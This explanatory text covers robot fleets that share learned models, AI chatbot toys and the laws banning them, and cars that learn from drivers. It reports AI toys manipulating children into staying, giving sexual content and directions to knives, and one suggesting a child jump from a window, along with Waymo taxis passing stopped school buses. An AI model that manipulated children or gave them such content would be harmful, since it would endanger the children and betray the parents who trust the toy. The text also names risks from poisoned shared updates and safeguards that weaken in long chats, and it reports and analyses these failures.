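Robots from one maker have a simpler way to share conventions, because fleet learning gives all of them the same model. The steps are much like the car makers' cycle of logging, retraining and releasing, except that the machines can do some of the training themselves:

1. Each machine records its experience.
2. It uploads those records, or it trains its own copy of the model on them and uploads the changed parameters.
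3. A central computer trains one model on the pooled records, or merges the parameters that the machines have sent.
4. Engineers test the new model on old tasks as well as new ones.
5. The maker releases the model to a few machines, watches them, and then releases it to the rest.

Training on each machine and merging the parameters is called federated learning. The standard way to merge is a weighted average:

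θ_new = Σ (n_k / n) · θ_k

where θ_k holds the parameters from machine k, n_k is the number of examples it trained on and n is the total. If one machine ends with a parameter at 2 after 300 examples and another ends with it at 6 after 100, the merged value is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.

Averaging the machines' parameters can go wrong when they have learned different conventions. Suppose a parameter of +1 makes a robot keep left in a doorway and −1 makes it keep right. If half the fleet has learned each, the average is 0, and the merged model may head for the middle. Pooling the data doesn't automatically prevent this, but engineers with access to the recordings may notice that the two conventions come from different sites. They can then add the site as an input to the model.

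*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) compares what machines can share. The last row of the table follows from the doorway example.

| | Pooling data | Pooling parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Machines with different models | Usually only machines with the same model design |
| Privacy | Recordings leave the home or plant | Recordings stay on the machine |
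| Amount to send | Large for images | Often much smaller |
| Unusual cases | Machines can send them as examples | They disappear into the average |
| Tracing an error | Engineers can look at the examples | Engineers see only numbers |

Sharing changed parameters protects privacy only partly, because they can still reveal something about the data behind them. They can also be large. A robot model with five billion parameters takes up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, as much as four or five hours of high-definition video at 5 megabits per second. It would make more sense for machines with models of that size to share small add-on modules.

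### Machines that learn separately and share

Both kinds of pooling usually give the fleet one central model. Soltoggio and colleagues, including Siegelmann of the DARPA programme, propose a looser arrangement in which each machine would keep learning throughout its life, pursue its own objectives and exchange knowledge directly with others. It could broadcast what it has learned, or wait until it meets an unfamiliar task and then check whether another machine can already do it. A maintenance robot facing a new type of valve, for example, might request a module for it from a robot in another plant.

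Robots that share what they learn are expected to learn faster, and losing a few of them should destroy little of what the group has learned. A dangerous mistake might also need to happen only once. In research that Soltoggio and colleagues review, agents add their catastrophic actions to a shared dataset so that others can avoid them.

A collective of robots that share what they learn is still mostly a vision. The paper's graphs of how it would learn are illustrations, not measurements, and the field has no common standard for exchanging knowledge. One existing system lets agents request small masks, which select the parts of a network to use for a particular task, but it only works if all the agents have the same underlying network.

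### One fault in every machine

When robots share a learned model, they can all develop the same fault at once, even if the average number of faulty robots doesn't change. Suppose 10,000 robots learn separately and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning a certain dangerous habit. About ten will learn it, and the maker can find and repair them. If all 10,000 share one model with the same 1 in 1,000 chance, the average is still ten, but either every robot has the habit or none does.

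Shared faults also weaken the checks that machines make on each other. Suppose a repair robot and an inspection robot each overlook a loose bolt once in 1,000 jobs. If their errors are independent, both miss it once in a million jobs, but if they use the same vision model and miss the same bolts, both can miss it once in 1,000.

Buying machines from two makers may not prevent them from sharing a weakness. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety in Embodied AI* that many systems are built on the same few vision components, so a weakness in one component affects every system that uses it. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in robots and self-driving cars, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat cloud training and software updates as one layer of a larger system and note that failures rarely stay in the layer where they start.

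Just a few machines can bring bad data into the fleet by accident, for example through a miscalibrated sensor or a careless teacher. Suppose 99 robots each send an update that raises a grip setting by 1 unit, and one with a broken sensor sends an increase of 1,000. The average increase is almost 11 units. Someone could also corrupt shared knowledge on purpose, and Soltoggio and colleagues warn that fast, automatic sharing could make the consequences worse than in older information systems.

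### Defences and what they cost

A central computer can merge the proposals by taking the median instead of the average. In the grip example, the median is 1, so the broken sensor has no effect. But if three of the hundred robots work in a cold store and have correctly learned to grip icy handles harder, their proposals have no effect either. The median also doesn't filter out bad proposals that look ordinary, and in federated learning the engineers have no recordings they could use to check which proposals are right.

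Soltoggio and colleagues suggest that a machine accept knowledge only from a close group of trusted machines or, more effectively, test it before use. A trusted machine with a faulty sensor can still pass on errors. Testing protects only against failures that it can reveal, and a small robot may lack the computing power to run many tests.

Releasing an update in stages limits how many robots a faulty update can reach, but rare faults may take a long time to appear. Suppose a fault causes an average of one accident per 100,000 hours of work. If 100 robots in a fleet of 10,000 try the update for eight hours a day, the first accident will come after about 125 days on average. If the whole fleet used it, the first accident would come after little more than a day on average.

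A staged release can also bring back the doorway problem if the update changes the side on which robots pass. When a share f of the fleet has the update, the probability that a random meeting is between an old and a new version is 2f(1 − f), which is 18% when a tenth of the fleet has it and 50% when half does. The maker can avoid most of these mixed meetings by updating one whole building at a time.

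Soltoggio and colleagues regard a diverse collective of independent machines as a safety feature because it doesn't depend on one central model. That protection fails if the machines all adopt the same bad lesson. Diversity also makes coordination harder, as the fall from 94% to 22% in *Heave-Ho* suggests. A sensible compromise would be for the machines to share a few simple, written conventions, such as who goes first through a door, but keep their systems that check for danger separate.

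If a bad update gets through, a maker with one central model can roll back the whole fleet. In a collective without a centre, deleting a harmful skill from some machines may not be enough, because others may already have copied it and blended it into their own parameters. Separate, labelled modules would be easier to remove, but a recall would still need a record of which machines had taken which module. Soltoggio and colleagues concede that it may be unclear who is responsible in such a collective.

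## What do toys that adapt to a child do, and are they safe?

Some talking toys adapt to a child by saving information and using it in later conversations. The language model that writes their replies normally doesn't learn from what the child says. Researchers have found that robots which adapt their lessons can help children learn. However, those robots chose from prepared material, while a toy with a language model can say almost anything. In product tests in 2025 and 2026, some AI toys discussed sex with testers or told them where to find knives. California and New York have since passed temporary bans on selling toys with companion chatbots.

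### How an AI toy produces a reply

Suppose a five-year-old called Mia tells a toy rabbit that she is scared of dogs. A typical toy responds as follows:

1. The microphone records her, and the toy sends the sound over Wi-Fi to a server.
2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into text.
3. The maker's software assembles a longer text for the language model. It contains the maker's instructions (for example, to act as a friendly rabbit talking to a young child), any saved notes about Mia, the conversation so far and her latest sentence.
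4. The language model writes a reply.
5. In some designs, a separate filter checks the reply for unsuitable content.
6. Another program turns the reply into speech, and the toy plays it.

Afterwards, the software may save the note "Mia is scared of dogs". The next week, it includes that note in step 3, and the rabbit tells her a story without a dog. In the notation for robots, the note is part of the context C, and the parameters θ stay the same. If her parents delete the note, the rabbit can tell her stories with dogs again.

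The toy can also change for reasons unrelated to Mia. Its maker may rewrite the instructions, or the language model's supplier may replace the model with a newer one. If the maker trains a later model on many children's conversations, that is fleet learning.

Toys also differ in when they listen. *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report from the American consumer group PIRG (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), describes one toy that records only while the child holds down a button. Another waits for a wake word and keeps recording for ten seconds after the child stops speaking. A third listens all the time, which the testers discovered when it started talking during a nearby conversation.

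### What adaptive robots have done for children

In 2018, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues published a month-long home trial, *Improving social skills in children with ASD using a long-term, in-home social robot*. Twelve autistic children aged 6 to 12 each spent 30 minutes a day playing with a robot and a caregiver. The games involved telling stories about emotions, seeing things from another person's point of view and putting events in order. The robot adjusted the difficulty to each child's past performance.

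By the end, the children had improved at joint attention, which means attending to the same thing as another person. The researchers tested this with an adult and no robot, so the children had carried the skill over to people. Caregivers also reported more communication and less need for prompting. But the trial was small and had no comparison group of children without a robot, so some of the benefit may have come from a caregiver's attention for half an hour every day. Every child had an adaptive robot, so the trial can't show how much the adaptation contributed.

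Studies of robot tutors have tested adaptation more directly. In *The Effect of Personalization in Longer-Term Robot Tutoring* (2018), Leyzberg, Ramachandran and Scassellati studied 19 first-graders from Spanish-speaking homes who were learning English. Children scored higher on the final test if the robot had chosen lessons on skills they still lacked. With about ten children in each group, a few strong pupils could account for much of the difference in scores.

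*A Model-Free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization of an Autonomous Social Robot Companion for Early Literacy Education* (Park, Grover and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger trial. It ran for three months in schools with 67 children aged 4 to 6 who were bilingual or learning English. For one group, the robot used reinforcement learning to develop a separate policy for each child that chose the next story. These children learned and remembered more of the target words than children whose robot followed a fixed curriculum or children who had no robot.

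This is learning in use in the full sense, because each child's experience changed the policy itself. The system aimed to improve the child's engagement and language skills. A toy rewarded only for engagement can learn to plead with a child to stay, which doesn't teach the child any words.

A robot's lessons may matter more to a child's learning than its body does. In *Second Language Tutoring Using Social Robots*, Vogt, van den Berghe and colleagues (2019) taught English words to 194 young Dutch children. Those who had a robot and a tablet learned about as much as those who had only the tablet. Parents who want adaptive vocabulary practice for their child may therefore not need a toy that acts like a friend.

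None of these robots held open-ended conversations. If the storytelling robot adapted badly, a child heard a story that was too hard or too dull, but one that a person had approved. PIRG accepts that chatbots could support children's learning, as The National (2025) reports, and refers to research in which they improved children's language and literacy. It objects to putting them into toys without proper safeguards.

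### What happened when testers talked to the toys

Murray and colleagues tested four toys in 2025. Some had safeguards that made them more suitable for children than an ordinary chatbot, but the safeguards varied and sometimes failed completely. One of the toys, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, discussed sexual topics at length and raised new ones by itself. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models a day after the report came out, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear.

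PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* give the results for individual toys. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* adds details from R.J. Cross, who worked on both reports.

| Toy | What PIRG found in 2026 |
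|---|---|
| GoLabs AI Panda | Sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and instructions for lighting a match |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Sexually explicit answers for the second year running, and directions to bleach, knives and plastic bags |
| Ebloma ILY Yeti | Mostly blocked mature content, but suggested where to find dangerous objects |
| Ropet Kamomo | Listened whenever it was on, and took photos even in the mode that should prevent this |
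| Curio Grok | Listened whenever it was on |
| FoloToy Kumma | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even in longer chats |
| Miko 3 | No longer clingy when the user leaves, and parents can turn the chatbot off |

A PIRG associate told CBS News that all seven toys gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects, a failure the table leaves out (*Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping*).

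Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, reached a similar conclusion with different tests. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) covered the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 in January, judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". In November, its Youth AI Safety Institute published a test of five Wi-Fi toys. Some replies were unsuitable for the child's age, and some could undermine relationships with family and friends, according to ConsumerAffairs' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for five years*. During the organisation's testing, a researcher told Miko 3 that they liked jumping off high things, and the robot suggested a window or the roof. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described this exchange when she signed the state's ban on AI chatbot toys, according to FOX 5 NY's *Hochul signs 5-year ban on AI chatbot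 toys in New York*.

The testers were adults looking for failures, and Cross said it took extended questioning to get past the safeguards. The 27% is therefore not the chance that an ordinary remark gets a bad reply. But even a much lower rate would matter. If a toy gave one harmful reply in 1,000 exchanges and a child had 50 exchanges a day, the child would hear a harmful reply about every 20 days, and 10,000 such children would hear about 500 a day in total.

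The second year of tests also shows that makers can fix some of these problems. Kumma went from the worst result in 2025 to one of the better ones in 2026. Alilo's bunny failed again, although the company had announced a detailed review after the first failure.

### Why safeguards weaken during a conversation

According to Cross, the bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. Both toys started out talking as if to a child and later lost that context. Testing them with single questions would miss this.

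The way the software assembles the model's input suggests two possible causes. The first is that the conversation comes to outweigh the maker's instructions. If the instructions take up 300 words and the child and toy together speak 100 words a minute, then after half an hour the input contains 3,000 words of conversation, and the instructions make up only 9% of the total. Language models tend to continue in the manner of the text they receive, so a conversation that has slowly become more adult can make the next reply more adult too. The second is that the software may drop the oldest parts of a long conversation to reduce computation. If the child mentioned being four only at the beginning, the model then no longer has that information.

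Makers can repeat the instructions before every reply, or use a filter that checks each reply without the earlier conversation. They can also end a session after a fixed time and start the next one with no conversation history.

That last remedy fails if the toy remembers old conversations. The panda was the only one of the seven with a longer-term memory, and it could resume a conversation a month later. Turning it off and on again didn't restore its safeguards once they had broken down. A teenager could spend 40 minutes provoking the toy, and a four-year-old could pick it up the next day with its safeguards still broken. In the research on coding agents, memories of ordinary work similarly made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though its weights hadn't changed. A toy with memory therefore needs a reset that parents can find and, if several children use it, separate profiles.

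### Claims of love and reluctance to say goodbye

If a child says "I love you" to a toy that runs on a language model, the toy may well answer "I love you too", because people usually answer that way. An instruction to act as the child's best friend makes this more likely. The model can produce this answer without feelings or any experience with the child, but a young child may believe it.

Two of the four toys in PIRG's 2025 test sometimes discouraged the tester from leaving. These tests don't show whether any of the toys learned to do this by being rewarded for engagement. Miko's improvement in 2026 suggests that a maker can remove the behaviour once it decides to.

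Toy makers may have a financial reason to keep children attached. Alilo's chatbot costs $4.99 a month, so the company earns more from a child who stays attached for a year than from one who gets bored after a week. Common Sense Media criticises this link between attachment and subscriptions, and its page *AI Toys* describes the attachment as deliberately designed.

The product tests can't show how such attachment affects a child over time, because the testers were adults and no children grew up with the toys. Cross pointed out that the long-term effects may remain unknown until the first generation of users has grown up. Common Sense Media advises parents to avoid AI companion toys for children aged 5 and under.

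New York has also passed a law on chatbot behavior, separate from its toy ban. *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that companion chatbots may not suggest to anyone under 18 that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The law also forbids flattery and encouragement to keep secrets, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, warned that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, so it may be hard to tell a friendly reply from a prohibited one.

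The bill would also limit learning in use. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, a companion could not use personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The rabbit could leave dogs out of Mia's story today, but probably not next week. The rule would limit manipulation based on a child's fears, but would also prevent some considerate behaviour.

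### What the toy keeps about a child

A toy that adapts to a child needs a record of that child, and the record can leak. In January 2026, Greenberg reported in Wired's *An AI Toy Exposed 50,000 Logs of Its Chats With Kids to Anyone With a Gmail Account* that two security researchers had signed in to a web portal for Bondu, a talking stuffed toy, with an ordinary Google account. They could read about 50,000 conversations, along with children's names, birth dates and family details. The company closed the portal within minutes of hearing from them and said it had found no sign that anyone else had gained access.

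The researchers could see the information without breaking any protection because the company had failed to restrict access to it. The company had collected it to personalise conversations. If it had kept only a few preferences, such as a favourite animal, the same mistake would have exposed far less. Cross told KERO that what a child says typically reaches several companies, so one careful toy maker may not be enough to keep it private. Murray and colleagues add that criminals can use recordings to imitate a child's voice, for example to convince parents that someone has kidnapped their child.

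Some toys let parents read transcripts in an app, but transcripts are an unreliable way to supervise a conversation because they depend on speech recognition, which has long had trouble with young children. In *Child Speech Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), Kennedy, Lemaignan and colleagues found that it performed poorly with children of about five, although the technology has improved a great deal since. When the software mishears a child, the language model answers the misheard sentence, so the transcript can look consistent. A parent would have to listen to the recording to notice the error, and keeping recordings creates a further privacy risk.

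A simpler control is a switch that turns off the chatbot. Parents can now turn off the chatbot on Miko 3 and keep the games and stories that came with the robot.

### The bans in California and New York

California acted first when its governor approved Senate Bill 867 on 10 September 2026. From 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031, the law bans making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026). It defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16, though an earlier version in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) set the limit at 18. The Assembly passed the bill by 74 votes to 1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, which describes the ban as a pause to give lawmakers time to update toy safety rules.

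Hochul signed New York's ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and younger on 24 November 2026. Anews' *New York bans AI chatbot toys for 5 years* (2026) reports that the ban takes effect on 22 February 2027 and lasts five years. Shops could therefore still sell the toys for Christmas 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the attorney general seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. FOX 5 NY reports that it was unclear whether officials would inspect shops.

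Whether either law applies depends on what the software does, but the laws use different definitions. California defines a companion chatbot as software with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". It must also be able to meet a person's social needs, for example by seeming human and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The state exempts a stand-alone voice assistant if it neither sustains a relationship nor is likely to elicit an emotional response.

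The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system that simulates a sustained human or human-like relationship by keeping information from earlier interactions to personalise later ones, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A system must do all three to meet the definition.

Suppose a toy dog sits, rolls over and barks when a child tells it to, and remembers nothing. It understands a few words, but it doesn't sustain a relationship, save information or ask questions, so neither ban should apply. On a plain reading, which courts have yet to test, the definitions would sort other toys like this:

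| Toy | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Dog that only follows spoken commands | Not covered | Not covered |
| Robot pet that adapts to petting but can't talk | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| Talking toy that forgets every conversation | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| Talking toy that remembers the child but never asks about feelings unprompted | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
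| Talking toy that remembers the child and asks how they feel | Covered | Covered |

The second row describes toys like Moflin, whose appeal is that it changes with its owner. The third row is more worrying for safety, because a toy can tell a child where to find knives without remembering anything about the child. A maker could try to avoid New York's ban by removing the emotional questions, and the toy's safeguards might be no better. The laws therefore mainly target artificial friendship, although many of the failures that prompted them involved dangerous or sexual information.

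Both bans also apply to making and selling toys, but don't require families to give up the ones they own. Neither text mentions software updates, so it is less clear how the bans would apply to a toy that gains a chatbot through an update after a family buys it.

### Bans, studies and safety rules

The Toy Association, the American toy industry's trade group, opposes moratoriums and wants studies of the toys' safety instead. It has also written safety guidelines for makers. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that the draft with an age limit of 18 was broad enough to include tutoring tools designed around play. It also argued that a temporary ban only postpones the decision about how to regulate the toys.

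Lowering the age to 16 narrowed California's law but didn't settle the point about tutors. A company that combined the storytelling robot from the 2019 trial with a language model might have to argue that its product was for teaching, not play. The objection about delay depends on what happens during the ban. The sponsor of New York's bill promised time for experts to study the toys, and the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* mentions an interagency task force, but the text the legislature passed includes no task force and orders no study.

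Congress could order a national study. Members have introduced a federal bill on AI toys, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*. A useful study would have to follow children for months and compare toys with and without memory, which neither the product tests nor the tutoring trials did. Makers could help by giving researchers access to conversation logs, with parents' consent.

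Without waiting for the laws, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed listings for the toys PIRG had flagged, KERO reports. On 23 November, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend all sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 until independent tests show they are safe. The coalition found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site. Many were promoted for children as young as 3 but had an age setting of 16 to 18.

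The European Union has chosen safety requirements over a ban. From 1 August 2030, its new Toy Safety Regulation, adopted in 2025, will require makers to assess a toy's risks before they sell it, including risks to children's mental health from digital features. An assessor who examines a new toy with an empty memory could still miss the panda's fault, which appeared only after half an hour of conversation and survived a restart.

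## What do cars learn from drivers and traffic, and what do drivers learn from them?

Carmakers already sell cars that save a driver's habits, and they train driving models on data from their fleets. No carmaker is publicly known to sell a car that retrains its own driving model on the road. Drivers also adapt to their cars. They watch a system less closely when it usually works well, and a software update can change the system so that it no longer behaves as they expect.

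### Three things called learning

Some cars store what a driver does or prefers. In 2021 the Chinese maker XPeng introduced a parking function that saves a route after the owner has driven it once. The car can then repeat the route, but its driving model stays the same. Most systems don't store the owner's driving style. They typically offer a few preset modes, such as "sport" or "comfort", and let the owner choose (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, *Drive My Way*, 2026).

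Makers also retrain a shared model on fleet data and release new versions of it. In an April 2025 post, reproduced in Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, Tesla wrote that a ride service for its employees "helps us develop & validate FSD networks". FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's driver-assistance system, which a person must supervise. The British company Wayve trains a driving model and supplies it to carmakers, and Nissan plans to use it from its 2027 financial year. The Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto send retrained models to their cars over the air.

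Improvements and faults both come in software versions that many cars share, so when Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, recalled faulty software, it identified the fault by release date. Even so, companies sometimes describe these releases as if the car itself were learning. Waymo said in January 2026 that its driving system "is continuously improving", as Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*.

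A car that learned in the strongest sense would change its own driving parameters on the road. Engine computers have long done something similar by correcting the fuel mixture as the engine ages, but this doesn't affect when the car overtakes or how close it gets to a cyclist.

### Does retraining improve the driving?

A maker that retrains a driving model needs to know whether the new version drives better than the one in service. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContinualDrive* with two published planners, programs that choose a car's path once other software has located the traffic. They treated a trained copy of each planner as the version in service and retrained it on seven groups of recorded traffic situations, one after another.

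The retrained planners then went through two kinds of test. An open-loop test measures how far the planned path is from the path a human driver took. A closed-loop test lets the planner drive in a simulator, so that its early mistakes affect what happens next. In the 24 main runs, no retrained planner measurably beat the version in service in the closed-loop test. One planner's final version scored better than the original in 6 of 12 runs on the open-loop test, but worse in all 12 in the simulator.

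The other planner passed 48 of 56 simulated scenarios before retraining. After the team trained small add-on modules on the new data alone, the planner passed only 22. When the team also replayed some examples from the groups already used in training, the planner passed 49. Without replay, its driving score fell from 0.82 to 0.32 when the training data came in one order, but only to 0.78 in the reverse order.

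Training on all seven groups together recovered much of the loss, which favours retraining on pooled data over a long chain of small updates. The experiment shows that a maker relying on the wrong test could release an update that makes its cars drive worse. It doesn't show that Tesla's or Waymo's updates fail, since those companies have far more data and their own tests.

### A car that would learn on the road

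Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe SAGE, a method that hands control to an expert when a situation looks dangerous or unfamiliar and then learns from what the expert does. The expert can be a person, a set of rules or a separately trained policy.

SAGE predicts what will happen over the next few moments and calculates a risk score,

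F = β · c + (1 − β) · σ

where c is the predicted chance of a safety violation, σ is the model's uncertainty and β sets their relative importance. It hands over control when F exceeds a threshold, and the threshold falls when recent predictions have been poor. Suppose β is 0.5, c is 0.3 and σ is 0.5, so that F is 0.4. On a familiar road with a threshold of 0.5, the car drives on. On an unfamiliar road where the threshold has dropped to 0.3, it hands over.

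Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations with SAGE in simulated driving, in scenarios based on Waymo's recordings and in tests with a small mobile robot. They didn't test it on a road car. SAGE also needs an expert who is ready to take over, which the driver of an ordinary car may not be.

A driver's takeover isn't always a good example for a car to learn from. In July 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that a driver had overridden Tesla's Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).

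### How a car learns a driving style

Wang and colleagues built a system that drives in the style of a particular person. Thirty drivers filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving habits, then drove through 20 situations in a simulator, including merging, overtaking and braking for pedestrians. The computer turned each questionnaire into a list of numbers, z_p, and each stretch of driving into another list, z_b. Training brought the two lists for the same driver closer together and pushed those of different drivers apart, by minimising

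L = −log [ exp(sim(z_p, z_b) / τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_j, z_b) / τ) ]

where sim measures how alike two lists are, the sum runs over the questionnaires of all the drivers, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates them. Suppose there are two drivers and τ is 0.2. If a stretch of driving has a similarity of 0.8 to the right questionnaire and 0.2 to the wrong one, the right one gets 95% of the total and the loss is 0.05. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69.

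The driving model then receives the driver's list as an extra input. It plans an ordinary movement, then adds a small personal correction to the speed and steering. Ten evaluators compared the results with recordings of four drivers and gave average similarity ratings from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. The style training had not included two of the drivers, so the system relied on the questionnaire for them. A new owner could therefore get a "personal" style before the car had recorded any of their driving.

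The system also accepts spoken requests, such as "I'm late for work". When asked to drive aggressively, it gives more weight to speed and allows a shorter time to collision, so the driver's style changes the safety margin as well as the comfort. The tests all took place in a simulator, where the car completed 67.4% of routes with aggressive instructions and 71.6% with conservative ones. In emergency-braking tests, an aggressive instruction lowered one driver's overall score from 95 to 84.

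*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces driving style to a single number, learned from comparisons between pairs of drives. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) lightly adjusts a driving model to suit an individual.

A system described in *LLM4AD* (2024) comes closer to learning from its owner in use. It learns through stored memory, by saving a person's instructions, the control settings it chose and the person's feedback, and consulting them when it next adjusts the steering and speed controllers. *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024) reports trials of such a system in a 2019 Lexus on a test track. The trials covered simple manoeuvres, such as accelerating to 50 km/h and overtaking, and one measure of success was how often people took over.

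### Do people want a car that drives like them?

Liu and colleagues assume that people expect an automated car to drive much as they do. Basu, Yang and colleagues tested that assumption with 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018). Each student drove in a simulator and later returned to ride as a passenger. They experienced an aggressive style, a defensive style, another student's style and their own, without knowing that one was theirs.

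On the whole, the students preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% chose the style they thought was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One student complained that a car left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably", although it was repeating that student's own driving.

However, six of the 15 participants never preferred a style different from their own, and the difference between participants' own and preferred styles was significant on only two of the four tasks. The participants were few and mostly young, and their simulator didn't move, so they couldn't feel the car brake or turn.

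In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024) put 32 German drivers in a moving simulator of a winding country road. The researchers secretly recorded how each person steered and later replayed it, along with three standard styles, in clear weather and in rain.

| Style | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
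|---|---|---|
| Passive, moving away from oncoming traffic | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Replay of the person's own steering | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Sporty, cutting corners | 5.7 | 3.0 |

Only 18% clearly recognised their own driving. The replay may have scored badly partly because it reproduced small steering errors, which people notice more as passengers. The software controlled the speed throughout, so the study provides little evidence about how people want a car to accelerate or brake. Earlier studies disagree on whether people prefer their own style, and Haselberger and colleagues suggest that people could come to prefer more aggressive driving as they grow to trust automated cars.

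### What a car should copy

Recordings of someone's driving don't show how that person wants to be driven. Suppose an owner drives one second behind the car in front but feels comfortable as a passenger only at two seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car that copies the owner leaves a gap of 30 metres instead of the 60 the owner would want. The car may also copy bad habits, such as speeding through a village.

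The car would do better to learn from the owner's reactions as a passenger. It could start with a cautious style, let the owner compare alternatives and record requests to slow down. *MAVERIC* (2023) offers a way to make a car drive more or less aggressively than its user, which would let a maker use someone's driving as a starting point without copying it. The right setting would still depend on the situation. In Haselberger's study, for example, people found the sporty style less comfortable in rain.

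Basu and colleagues point out that owners may readily accept a car that drives more calmly than they do, because they are likely to think it drives the same way. But other road users don't choose how the owner's car drives. A cyclist needs the same safe distance whether or not the owner likes sporty driving, so the maker should set that minimum itself.

Even a passenger's reactions can mislead. An owner who doesn't intervene may be satisfied with how the car drives, or may have stopped watching.

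### Why drivers watch less

Psychologists call poor monitoring of a machine that usually works "automation complacency". In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people supervise an automatic system while doing other tasks in a flight simulation. People noticed about 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it stayed constant.

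Researchers have seen a similar effect on public roads. Reagan and colleagues followed 20 volunteers in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021). After a month, drivers whose cars could keep to the centre of the lane were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel.

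Drivers supervising an automated car can crash even while watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable system on a test track for half an hour. The car in front then changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the obstacle while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits.

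Drivers also need time to take over from an automated car. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car travels about 80 metres in that time, and the driver's first reaction may be wrong.

Safer software doesn't automatically make a supervised car safer. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 100 trips and the driver catches 95% of these mistakes. That leaves 5 uncaught mistakes in 10,000 trips. An update then cuts the mistakes to one in 500 trips, but the driver relaxes and catches only 70%, which leaves 6. These numbers are invented, but they show why a maker has to test the car and driver together.

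### When an update changes the car

Drivers learn where a car needs help. An owner may learn to take over at a certain roundabout and relax on the bridge after it. An update can make that knowledge wrong, even if the car's average performance stays about the same.

After retraining, one of the planners in *ContinualDrive* failed 9 of the 32 scenarios it had previously passed and passed 5 that it had previously failed, though its average driving score showed no clear change. If those scenarios were places on an owner's commute, the owner would be relaxed in nine places where the car now needs help. The owner wouldn't learn this from release notes that mention only "improved performance".

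Few studies have measured how drivers' attention changes after an update. A carmaker could measure this by comparing takeovers and glances away from the road before and after the update. It could also list the kinds of situations the new version handles worse, and ask drivers to supervise more closely for the first few trips.

People outside the car also have to adapt. Blad reports that the Atlanta school district urged its bus drivers to take extra care if they saw a Waymo near a scheduled stop.

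### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights while children get on or off. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them while the lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, so the software could treat a waiting taxi as blocking the bus and move it on.

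The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 until the 5 November release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. Waymo finished updating the taxis on 17 November and announced a formal recall of more than 3,000 vehicles in December.

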